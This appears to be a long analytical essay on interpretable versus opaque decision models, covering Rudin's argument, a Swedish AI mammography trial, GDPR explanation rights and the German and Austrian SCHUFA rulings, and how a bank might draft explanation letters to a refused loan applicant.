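### Testing the reasons for a mandate

A readable model lets people contest the actual grounds of a decision. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) argues that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. The bank can reply that the explanation was slightly off and the decision stands. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) points out that people may also agree on the facts but dispute the reasoning behind a decision. The loan applicant needs to see only her data to correct a wrong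 moving date, but she needs to know how the model used the date to argue that a correct one should have counted for less.

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, describes an Australian algorithm for identifying people who had earned too much while claiming benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned 26,000 dollars in half the year and nothing in the other half. The algorithm would assign her 1,000 dollars for every two-week period, including those when she had no work and correctly claimed benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing the details of their own case. A list of each input's contribution, with "income" at the top, would not have revealed the averaging. But the calculation was simple from the start, and this helped nobody until people knew about it.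 A mandate for readable models would therefore also have to require disclosure.

Errors are also easier to diagnose in a readable model. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google used air-quality predictions from BreezoMeter's proprietary model. The model rated the air as good when other models rated it dangerously bad and people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin says we will never find out why. People noticed the failure without reading the model, by comparing its predictions with other evidence, but they would have needed access to the model to find the cause. Readability helps less with mistakes in single cases, since the people who priced apartments with a visible formula still followed it when it was badly wrong.

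Rudin's data-entry example is a weaker argument against opacity. If each of the 130 entries behind a COMPAS score independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73). Rudin notes that a typing mistake could lead to different bail decisions for two identical defendants, which is unfair to whichever one it harms.

| Entries on the form | Forms with at least one error |
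|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 18.2% |
| 130 | 72.9% |

This calculation uses only the length of the form. A neural network with five inputs would have errors in about 5% of its forms, while a readable point score with 130 items would have them in 73%. The example therefore supports short forms, and it favours readable models only because their builders usually keep them short. Readability helps later, because a defendant can tell which mistakes affected the score if the form shows the points for each entry.

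Judges and loan officers often have information that a model doesn't use. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to weigh that alongside the score themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it is left out. They could learn this from a published list of inputs, even if the formula stayed secret.

The formula helps more when the officer wants to discount a factor the model counted. Suppose the loan applicant moved because a flood destroyed her home. The officer can see that the short stay added 0.20 to her risk, subtract it, and approve the loan at a risk of 0.40. But an officer who can rerun an opaque model without the short stay gets the same answer. Rudin's argument is therefore more convincing in the case of a judge who receives a score and cannot rerun the model.

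Her remaining reason is that sellers do not bear the consequences of their models' mistakes. A prisoner may serve extra years because of an error in a complicated risk score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. Rudin compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A mandate would make sellers answerable for choosing an opaque model unnecessarily, but it would not make them pay for wrong predictions, and a carelessly built readable model could cause the same harm. Legal liability for errors would address the incentive more directly, but an injured person would first have to prove the error, which is much easier with a readable model.

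### Would proof of good results be enough?

Patients may care more about whether a system works than whether anyone can read it. Buijsman discusses a 2019 argument by the philosopher Alex John London that accuracy should come first in fields where people don't understand the underlying causes well. London reasons that a less accurate system misses some diseases and sends other patients for unnecessary tests. Doctors have long used treatments they couldn't explain, such as aspirin, which they prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

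A Swedish trial of breast screening supports this view. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan. The AI software was Transpara, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes as based on a convolutional neural network, an opaque kind of image model. Transpara sent scans with the top risk score to two radiologists and the rest to one, and it also helped radiologists detect cancers.

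| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that emerged after screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The higher detection rate was statistically significant, but the fall in cancers that emerged later was not (the ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18). Still, screening with AI support found more cancers with no more false alarms and took less of the radiologists' time.

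The trial is strong evidence against a flat ban, which would have kept Transpara out of the clinic. It is much weaker evidence against Rudin's mandate, because it did not include a readable model. The mandate would allow Transpara unless somebody produced a readable model that worked as well.

The trial also avoids Buijsman's main objection to London, that an accurate model doesn't guarantee good decisions. Buijsman cites an experiment in which recruiters with a more accurate model did worse than those with a less accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. Gommers and colleagues measured how many cancers the radiologists and software found together, so their results already include the effect of any such drop in effort.

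Lenders and courts can rarely produce evidence this good. To learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, a bank would have to lend to some of them at random. A court that detains someone never learns what that person would have done if released. Accuracy on past cases is a poor substitute for such a trial, because the records of those cases lack the same outcomes.

Evidence from a trial also applies to a particular version of the software, which in the Swedish trial was Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 1.7 gave the top risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and version 2.1 to 93.5%. The newer version is probably better, but another update could make the software worse, so a regulator that relies on results has to keep collecting them.

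### Keeping the opaque part away from the decision

Buijsman would allow opaque models in high-stakes work if people can explain the final decision without referring to the model. In one of his examples, a health insurer's software automatically pays claims that score high enough. Employees assess the other claims without AI help, so whoever rejects a claim can give the claimant reasons. In another, a system suggests tests that would help settle whether a patient has sepsis, and the doctors base their diagnosis on test results they understand.

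A bank could copy the insurer by letting an opaque model approve low-risk applicants and sending the rest to officers who don't see the score. This protects the people whose cases reach a human, but it doesn't help people harmed by an automatic result that looked favourable. In the Swedish trial, one radiologist instead of two read each scan that got a low score. If that radiologist missed a woman's cancer, nobody could fully explain why the software had rated her scan low-risk.

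Language models make this kind of separation more important. Leonelli argues that Rudin wrote when organisations could still choose between a readable and an opaque model, and that in many fields they no longer can because "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". A decision tree cannot read letters and case files, but the decision itself can often stay readable. Leonelli proposes using a language model to extract the facts and a Bayesian network, a diagram of explicit probabilities set by experts, to reach the conclusion. In the loan example, a language model could read bank statements to fill in A, B and C, and the printed formula could calculate the risk. The language model might still record a missed payment that never happened, but the applicant could see that entry and dispute it. Leonelli's system is so far only a design, and translating ordinary language into the network's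 categories remains unsolved.

### Are people any easier to read?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. A loan officer who says she refused someone because of high debt may have come up with that reason after deciding, much as a surrogate model's explanation may not reflect how the opaque model reached its output.

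Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects an argument with two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people, and that, if so, nobody should be concerned that it isn't more transparent. Even if the first premise is true, the second doesn't follow. A bank can choose readable software, but it can't make a loan officer's reasoning visible by redesigning her. A flaw in the bank's model also affects every application, not just the files that one prejudiced officer handles. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, likewise defend higher standards for algorithms in some situations. The comparison with people is still a reason not to replace an opaque model with unaided human judgement for the sake of transparency.

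Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, objects that "interpretability" has no precise meaning and that people want models to be interpretable only as a means to other ends. According to Buijsman, Krishnan thinks there are other ways to reach those ends. A model's reliability can justify relying on it, data on outcomes can reveal discrimination, and people who want to combine a model's output with their own judgement need to know only which inputs it used.

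She is largely right about discrimination between groups, as ProPublica showed by comparing COMPAS's error rates, but a defendant can't learn from such figures why he received his own score. Buijsman doubts that knowing the inputs would help people combine judgements, because showing people importance scores brought little improvement in experiments. This doesn't quite answer her point, because importance scores differ from a plain list of inputs, from which a judge could at least see what COMPAS leaves out.

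Rudin wants each field to define readability for itself. That makes sense for people building models, but it creates a practical problem for a mandate, because a company could call a list of 200 conditions readable. A regulator would need a test that a company can fail, such as whether a trained loan officer, given the printed model and an application, can work out the score by hand in ten minutes.

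### Gaming and trade secrets

If people know the formula, some will try to cheat it. Rudin replies that a well-designed score is hard to cheat, because raising a credit score should require becoming more creditworthy. In the loan example, paying down debt meets that standard, but changing the address doesn't, since a borrower could put her parents' address on the form and lower her predicted risk by 0.20 without becoming more likely to repay. Publishing the formula would reveal this weakness to applicants as well as to the bank's critics.

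Rudin's reply doesn't work for fraud detection. If criminals learn that a bank examines transfers above 10,000 euros, they will send 9,900. A mandate would need an exception for such cases, perhaps one that lets the regulator inspect the model confidentially instead of making the bank publish it.

She concedes more on trade secrets. Companies that charge for each prediction could lose their profits if customers could use a simple public model. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model, and thinks academics and charities might build some models for the public good. This could work for courts and hospitals, where a public body can pay. Private lenders compete partly on how well they predict default, so they would have less reason to invest in a model their rivals could copy.

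### Why institutions owe people explanations

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a complex, proprietary model to identify poorly performing teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy, which people in this position lack. This is the ability to represent your interests to decision-makers and to act on an understanding of their rules. It covers having a say in the rules, planning how to meet them and getting mistakes corrected. She thinks it matters most when institutions have power over people who can't realistically avoid them.

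To plan, people need to know the rules and what generally causes the outcomes that the rules reward. To contest a decision or influence the rules, they also need to know why those rules exist. Vredenburgh gives the example of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants would not have known what to do with the same information.

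A readable model shows which factors counted, but not whether they should count. Some employers, for example, use credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, though they are a doubtful measure of it. An applicant could see from a readable hiring model that her credit score lowered her rating, but not what the employer thought the score measured or whether it measured that well. Similarly, the bank could comply fully with Rudin's mandate by publishing the loan formula, without justifying the 0.20 for a short stay. A policy meant to protect applicants would also have to require that justification.

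Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that the law should require explanations only if they help people plan, reveal the actual reasons for a decision and support judgements such as blame. They think the prevailing methods often do none of this. A readable model does reveal the actual reasons, and it can help people plan, but whether anyone deserves blame depends on facts outside the model.

Vredenburgh would let decision-makers keep a complex model and explain it through simpler, general rules, with free experts to help people use them. But when the stakes are high and a decision imposes harms or withholds something people are entitled to, she would rule out opaque procedures that give people no opportunity to understand how to follow the rules. She allows more abstract explanations for benefits that people compete for, such as jobs.

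Vredenburgh's more permissive position depends on the simpler rules being accurate enough. She says that false explanations are useless or harmful, but she assumes that computer scientists already have cheap tools for producing good ones. The tests of LIME and SHAP make that doubtful, at least for a person who wants to know what would change the outcome in her own case. Without reliable tools, Vredenburgh's argument supports something closer to Rudin's mandate than she suggests.

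Other philosophers deny that there is a general right to an explanation. *No right to an explanation* argues that there is no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Cordasco and Véliz argue that self-advocacy cannot support a general right, because some decision-makers have to discover their criteria as they go, and requiring full explanations would make their decisions worse. For instance, a panel choosing between research proposals may work out what it values only by reading them. Cordasco and Véliz accept that legality, fairness and trust can still justify explanations in particular cases. Their objection is weaker when an institution, such as a benefits office, can state its criteria in advance.

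### When each position is strongest

Rudin's mandate is most convincing for bail and parole scores. The inputs are a few meaningful facts, short models have predicted about as well as long ones, and a mistake can keep someone in prison for years. Courts also can't easily test whether a score improves outcomes, so they have little evidence of good results to justify using a model they can't read.

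The reporting duty suits consumer credit, where the accuracy gap is often small but varies between lenders and may grow as opaque models improve. It would give regulators the figures they need to choose a margin before imposing a mandate. Those figures would be of little use unless someone independent checked that the lender had seriously tried to build a readable model.

The case for allowing an opaque model is strongest when a randomised trial has measured the final outcomes and no readable model has achieved equally good ones. Breast screening comes close to meeting these conditions, although the Swedish trial didn't test a readable alternative. A screening result also leads to further tests that doctors can explain, which strengthens the case.

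A complete ban on opaque models is hardest to defend where they save lives and easiest to defend where the decision is a punishment. Vredenburgh notes that a punishment is commonly thought legitimate only if people had a chance to avoid it by following the rules. People don't have that chance if nobody can tell them what the rules are, even if the model is accurate.

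## What the GDPR requires a person to be told

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people in the European Union a right to some explanation of an automated decision, even if no one can read the model behind it. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this right existed, because the binding article on automated decisions doesn't mention an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) confirmed the right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which began when a phone company refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month.

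### The articles and the recital

The duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's personal data. A bank that runs its own credit model is a controller, and so is a credit agency that calculates scores for banks.

| Provision | When it applies | What the controller owes the person |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | It collects data from her | Notice of any automated decision-making, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the expected consequences |
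| Article 14 | It gets data about her elsewhere | The same |
| Article 15(1)(h) | She asks | The same |
| Article 22(3) | It makes an automated decision because a contract requires it or she has consented | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, and a way to contest the decision |
| Recital 71 | It makes an automated decision that significantly affects her | The safeguards in Article 22(3), plus "an explanation of the decision reached" |

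Articles 13 to 15 refer to Article 22 for what counts as automated decision-making. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect her in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

If the bank in the loan example automatically sends a refusal when the predicted risk reaches 0.50, the refusal meets all three conditions. If a loan officer reads the file and can realistically decide otherwise, the decision is not solely automated, and the bank probably doesn't have to explain the model's logic. The regulation requires that information "at least" for Article 22 decisions, so the duty could be wider, but the highest courts in Austria and Germany have applied it only to those decisions. The applicant can get a copy of her data in either case,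 so she can still find a missed payment that the bank recorded by mistake.

Article 22 also restricts when a controller may make automated decisions. The decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Someone refused by an automated decision may therefore have two separate complaints: that the controller had no right to automate the decision, and that it failed to explain it.

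### Did the GDPR contain a right to an explanation?

The early dispute was about the last two rows of the table. Recital 71 includes an explanation among the safeguards, but Article 22(3) leaves it out. Recitals give the reasons for a law and help courts interpret it, but they don't create rights by themselves.

Goodman and Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the regulation would effectively create a "right to explanation". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in their 2017 paper, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. An earlier draft had included a right to have specific decisions explained, so lawmakers seemed to have dropped it on purpose. They argued that the right of access did not restore it. Even if recital 71 had been binding, it would have covered only the few decisions that are both fully automated and significant enough to qualify.

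Selbst and Powles replied the same year that the dispute had focused too much on the absence of the word "explanation" from the GDPR's articles. They argued that information about a decision's logic is "meaningful" only if it helps a person use her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. An organisation that gives her such information has, in effect, explained the decision.

The CJEU later reasoned much as Selbst and Powles had. But Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were right that the scope of Article 22 would limit who gets an explanation, and most of the recent court cases have been about that scope. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, which controllers could give whether or not the law required them.

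### When a credit score is itself the decision

Article 22 was hard to apply to credit scoring, because one company calculates the score and another turns the customer away. SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, argued that it made no decisions. According to the National Law Review's summary, it held that any harm came from the independent decision of the company using the score.

The CJEU rejected this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023). It held that calculating a score is already an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's main reasons, which were that a low SCHUFA score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal and that treating the score as mere preparation would have left a gap in legal protection. The bank could have said that it didn't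 know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, while SCHUFA could have said that the bank had made the decision.

The ruling gave people a right to ask the agency, which knows how the score works. But it also required an applicant to show that the lender had relied heavily on the score, and applicants usually can't see how a lender reaches its decisions.

### The ten-euro contract

The woman in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, whom the judgment calls CK, wanted to sign or extend a mobile phone contract. The operator refused because a credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough to pay ten euros a month.

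CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more. The Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency in October 2019, finding that CK could not understand from its account how it had arrived at her score. The agency had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

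That judgment became final, but the agency gave CK no further information. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had done enough. CK then sued the council in the Administrative Court of Vienna, which had to work out exactly what the agency should hand over and appointed an expert to advise it.

The score that the agency had shown CK indicated very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal rated her unable to afford ten euros a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's account did not match the facts. It asked the CJEU whether a person has a right to enough information to check that an explanation is true.

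According to the expert, the agency had to disclose at least four things:

- the personal data it had used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the exact ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before CK's score and the six months after, so that CK could check the answers.

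### What the CJEU decided

The Court gave its judgment on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK won in Austria. It held in paragraph 57 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. It reasoned in paragraphs 55 and 56 that a person can't properly contest a decision or comment on it without understanding why it was made.

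Paragraph 58 defines the right as requiring the controller to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. An account that is easy to follow but describes some other calculation is not enough. Under paragraph 65, the agency must explain any difference between CK's real profile and the score it had shown her. The Court did not discuss the harder question of how far this rules out explanations from a surrogate model.

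Under paragraph 59, the controller can't comply by just sending a complex formula or by describing every step of the process, because neither is concise and intelligible. Under paragraph 61, complexity does not free the controller from its duty. The person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used in the decision and how.

In paragraph 62 the Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not say that such a statement will always be enough. In the loan example, a letter saying only "with low debt you would have got the loan" would probably not satisfy paragraph 61, because it leaves out the applicant's address history. A letter stating how the risk changes with each of the three inputs would have a much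 better chance.

The Court did not go through the expert's list item by item. The table compares the list with what it did decide.

| What the expert wanted | The Court's position |
|---|---|
| Personal data used for each factor | CK must be able to understand which data the agency used (61) |
| The formula | Not enough by itself (59), and full disclosure is not necessarily required (60) |
| Her value for each factor | No specific ruling |
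| Ranges of data that get the same value | No specific ruling, though a statement about variations may be enough (62) |
| Scores from the surrounding year | If they contain other people's data, an authority or court must weigh the interests (74, 76) |

CK therefore won a right to an explanation but no general right to the materials needed to check it. She can check that the agency has the correct facts about her, because the ordinary right of access to personal data covers that (63). She may have to rely on a court or the data protection authority to check the calculation.

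### Who decides what is secret

Under EU law, a trade secret is information that is not generally known in the trade, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A scoring formula could easily qualify. Austrian law generally denied access that would compromise a business secret.

The CJEU held in paragraph 75 that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests have to be weighed in each case and a country can't fix the result beforehand. A controller that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides whether the person may see all or only part of it (paragraphs 74 and 76). Concern for secrets should not lead to a refusal to tell the person anything (paragraph 72).

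This changes the controller's incentives, because a controller that claims secrecy must now show the formula to an official who can check the claim. The GDPR binds the authority's staff to professional secrecy, so a company can't easily object that the official might leak the formula. The procedure is less helpful to someone who can't afford a long dispute. CK had to sue again to enforce a judgment in her favour, even though it was final.

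### Bayreuth and Vienna

German credit agencies had relied on a 2014 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice to keep their scoring secret. Under that decision, SCHUFA's algorithms and the weights of its inputs counted as business secrets, as a regional court explained on 29 April 2025, two months after the CJEU's ruling (LG Bayreuth, 2025). The regional court also noted that SCHUFA calculates its scores in bulk without human intervention, and that a person's score is the percentage of people in their group who meet their payment obligations.

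In Austria, the dispute became whether there had been a decision to explain. In April 2021, a man asked a credit agency for his data. The lower court found that a mail-order company had looked up his score in April 2019 and could automatically refuse customers with poor scores the option of paying by invoice or in instalments. The court did not establish whether the company had refused him anything.

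The Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, overturned that judgment on 11 June 2026. It held that the right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) applies only when a concrete automated decision significantly affects the person, not when such a decision is merely possible. The agency had mocked the lower court for extending the right to a score that might have contributed to a decision "somehow, somewhere, sometime". By the time of the ruling, the man had been pursuing his request for more than five years.

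### The German judgments of October 2026

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) took a similar view of what the law requires, but made it much easier to prove. It decided four cases against SCHUFA on 21 October 2026 (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). The legal reasoning in all four is almost identical, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026).

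*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), a lawyer's account of the first case, reports that in October 2023 SCHUFA sent the claimant a table of every score it had passed to its customers in the previous twelve months. The table gave a probability that he would meet his obligations and rated each type of data, such as earlier payment problems or the length of his credit history, on a scale from "++" to "–". The probabilities sent to a single bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why. The letter also gave a "base score" of 20.22%.

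The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that influenced the score most and to explain the score's significance. The Federal Court of Justice set the order aside because the Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had harmed the claimant. The scores matter legally only if a company relied heavily on them in deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The Dresden court must now check this for each score. The base score may not meet this test, since SCHUFA maintains that it calculates that score only for the person's own information and never sends it to anyone else.

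SCHUFA therefore won all four appeals, but the court's reasoning helps its opponents on two important points. First, a claimant only has to show that the agency sent a company his score and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the decision was largely due to the score, and the agency has to cast doubt on that. Six higher regional courts had demanded more from claimants. SCHUFA's side also argued that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, but the court replied that this duty does not show how much weight they give the score in practice.

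Second, where a score did lead to a decision, the 2023 letter was an inadequate explanation. SCHUFA must explain the criteria behind its rating of each type of data and how it weighs the types against one another. It must also explain obvious puzzles, such as why scores for the same bank differ widely. It doesn't have to supply a complex formula or every step of the calculation. The court rejected SCHUFA's general claim that such an explanation would reveal a business secret, because even a real secret has to be weighed against the person's interests.

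The presumption alone would not have been enough for the Austrian claimant, because he would still have needed to identify a refusal. It would help someone who knows that a shop rejected them just after looking up their score but can't prove why.

In the critical commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts"), Hubrig (2026) considers the new presumption the progressive part of the judgments. But Hubrig objects that people can look inside the system only after they have missed out on a loan or a flat, so a right meant to give them control over their data becomes a way to limit damage afterwards.

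She has a good legal argument. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide the same information about the logic at or near the time it collects the data, usually before any decision has harmed anyone. The CJEU treats those duties and the right of access as a whole, which suggests that "the existence of automated decision-making" can include decisions a controller plans to make. However, Article 15 refers back to Article 22, which covers only decisions with significant effects, and an unused score has not yet had such effects.

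### A wider right in German law

For scores in Germany, a new statute may largely overtake this argument. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) added section 37a to the Federal Data Protection Act, with effect from 20 November 2026. Anyone who calculates a score covered by the section must, on request, tell the person:

- which of her personal data and which criteria went into it
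- how the categories of criteria, and the individual criteria that influence the score most, are weighted against each other
- how much the particular score means
- which scores exist and who received them

As worded, this duty applies if a score exists, even without a refusal. It covers lenders' own scores as well as those of credit agencies, so the bank in the loan example would have to answer too. It also requires an explanation of how much a score means, which the Federal Court of Justice had held was outside the GDPR's right of access. Claimants may still need to word their claims carefully, because the statute uses two expressions, "most strongly" and "how much the score means", that the court found too vague for Dresden's order.

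In return, the section gives lenders and agencies a legal basis for automated scoring, but bars them from using age, sex, name, social media data, payments into and out of bank accounts, or address data. If the length of a person's stay at an address counts as address data, which seems likely, a German bank could no longer use input C. The highest risk the loan formula could produce would then be 0.40, and the refused applicant would get her loan, so the ban would help her more than even the best explanation of the input.

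The people in the October cases can't simply rely on the new section for letters SCHUFA sent in 2023. Since spring 2026, SCHUFA has been replacing its old model with a score based on twelve criteria, which it presents as more transparent.

### The fine against Uber

Most of these disputes began with one person's request, but a regulator imposed the largest penalty. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for breaking Articles 22 and 13, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice of 8 October 2026, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

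Between 2018 and 2022, Uber automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and permanently closed accounts whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while they were locked out. The Dutch authority found that these were fully automated decisions that the GDPR prohibited, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. It investigated after complaints from 171 French drivers, and handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

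Uber has stopped the practices, according to the notice, and has appealed against the fine. The amount covers both violations, so it doesn't show how large a fine for poor information alone would be. A controller can violate the GDPR before anyone makes an access request, because Article 13 requires it to inform people without being asked.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR on 19 November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) is a compromise draft, dated 21 May 2026, from the member states' negotiations on the package. It was a discussion text and did not change the law.

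The draft would make automated decisions easier to justify. At present, when a bank relies on the contract exception in Article 22, someone may object that automation was not "necessary" because a human could have made the decision. Under the draft, that alone would not stop the bank from automating the decision. If several automated methods work equally well, the bank should use the least intrusive one. The draft's explanatory recitals mention no change to the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", so a bank that automated more decisions would have more of them to explain.

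Article 13 would get a new exception for simple, direct relationships that involve little data and low risk, such as those between a craftsman and his clients. A bank that scores loan applicants would be very unlikely to qualify. People could still ask for information under Article 15.

The change most likely to affect refused applicants would let a controller reject or charge for a request as "excessive" if it was made with an abusive intention. The controller would have to demonstrate that intention, and repeated requests would not automatically count as abusive. One example is provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation. Another is a request meant to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", which lawyers could easily argue over, since people often ask for their data because they are thinking of going to court.

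## Answering a request for an explanation

Under the GDPR, a bank normally has one month to answer a request for an explanation, and it can take two more months if the request is complex. To explain the decision, it must already have kept the data and the model behind it.

### From the request to the letter

1. Identify the decision and who made it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the agency calculated a score and the phone company probably compared it with a fixed minimum, as Langenbucher and Bauer (2025), in *Explaining credit scores*, point out. The agency could explain the score, but only the phone company could explain the minimum. In the loan example the bank did both, so its letter has to cover the threshold of 0.50 as well as the formula.
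2. Recover the data and the model version used on the day. The bank should run the stored record through the stored model and check that the risk comes out at 0.60. If it doesn't, the bank is about to explain a decision it never made. The settings of any explanation tool belong in the same file, since SHAP's results depend on the variant and the background cases.
3. Choose the form of explanation. The bank should start from what the applicant may want to do next, such as correct a record, argue that a factor shouldn't count, or apply again.
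4. Test every statement in the draft against the model. For example, "a missed payment adds nothing unless debt is also high" takes four runs: with and without the missed payment, for a short stay and for a long one, with debt low each time.
5. Write it plainly and try it on readers. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, showed legal experts explanations of a credit decision, and the experts found them hard to understand and short of information. An ordinary applicant is unlikely to do better. The letter should also state how to contest the decision and who will review it.
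6. Keep the evidence. The GDPR requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complied. The bank should therefore keep the record, the model, the threshold, the test runs and the letter together. If it withholds the formula as a trade secret, an authority or court will need this file to weigh the claim.

### Four answers to the same applicant

The refused applicant has a recent missed payment, high debt and less than two years at her address. The first of the four letters lists types of data:

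> We assessed your application automatically, using your payment history, your debts and your time at your current address.

The explanation is true and anyone can understand it, but the bank could send the same letter to every applicant, including those it accepted. She learns that the bank used her address history, which some letters would leave out, but not what the bank recorded or how it affected the decision. She would have to make a second request before she could dispute anything specific.

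The bank could instead rank the inputs by their Shapley values:

> Your predicted risk of default was 50 percentage points higher than that of an applicant with none of these problems. Your short stay at your address accounts for 20 points, your missed payment for 15 and your high debt for 15.

The figures are correct for that baseline, which is named in the letter, as it would not be in many others, but they are easy to misread. Suppose the bank's threshold were 0.40 and the missed payment were a recording error. She would subtract 15 points from 60, get 45, and conclude that correcting the error wouldn't help. But her risk would actually fall to 0.30, and she would get the loan. She can use the letter to find facts to check, but it misleads her about which ones are worth disputing.

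A counterfactual is the easiest to act on:

> If your debt had been low and everything else the same, we would have approved the loan.

One run of the model confirms this. It is the weakest of the four as a basis for contesting the refusal, unless the debt itself is wrong. If the bank has the wrong moving date, correcting it would also get her the loan, but nothing in the letter would prompt her to check the date.

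With a model this small, the bank can put the whole rule into words:

> Every applicant starts with a predicted risk of 10%. Less than two years at your address adds 20 points. A recent missed payment and high debt together add 30 points, but either one alone adds nothing. We refuse loans at 50% or more. All three applied to you, so your predicted risk was 60%. Without any one of them, we would have approved the loan.

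This letter is exactly true. It takes longer to read than the others, and some applicants may find the pair of conditions confusing, but she can use it for every kind of challenge. She can correct a date, explain that a flood forced her to move, or ask why a recent move should count at all. Adding the recorded values, such as the moving date, would make errors easier to spot. The CJEU does not necessarily require a controller to disclose its formula, so a bank worried about gaming or competitors might refuse to send this version.

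A bank with an opaque model can't write the fourth letter, but it can do better than the other three. It can rerun her application with one input changed at a time, and then with two. With 30 inputs and one alternative value for each, this takes 465 runs: 30 single changes and 435 pairs. The bank can then report the recorded values that mattered, the changes that would have reversed the refusal, and any pair that matters only in combination. Each of these statements would be a fact about the model that made the decision. However, this method could still miss a combination of three inputs, and somebody has to choose the alternative values.

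### Who should write the counterfactual?

The CJEU suggested that telling a person how different data would have changed her result might be enough of an explanation. Langenbucher and Bauer doubt that this helps consumers. If only the company can run the model, it can pick examples that make it look good, and neither the consumer nor an outside observer can easily tell what it left out. They also object to the Court's reason for not giving people the formula, which was that a consumer couldn't understand it, because she could take it to an expert who could.

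Langenbucher and Bauer propose a neutral intermediary, probably a public body, that would examine the model directly, produce standardised explanations and send them to people who ask. This deals with selective explanations better than an audit of the company's own letters would. In simulations by Hinns and colleagues, an auditor with the provider's code usually failed to notice that the provider was avoiding certain counterfactuals. If the intermediary writes the explanation, the company can't abuse the choice of examples, though it still chooses the model. The public body would need every version of every lender's model, which is a lot to maintain, and Langenbucher and Bauer don't estimate the cost.

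They are less worried about trade secrets, because a local explanation usually reveals too little for anyone to reconstruct the model. That is probably true of a large model, but not of one as small as the model in the loan example.

### Can a surrogate describe the procedure "actually applied"?

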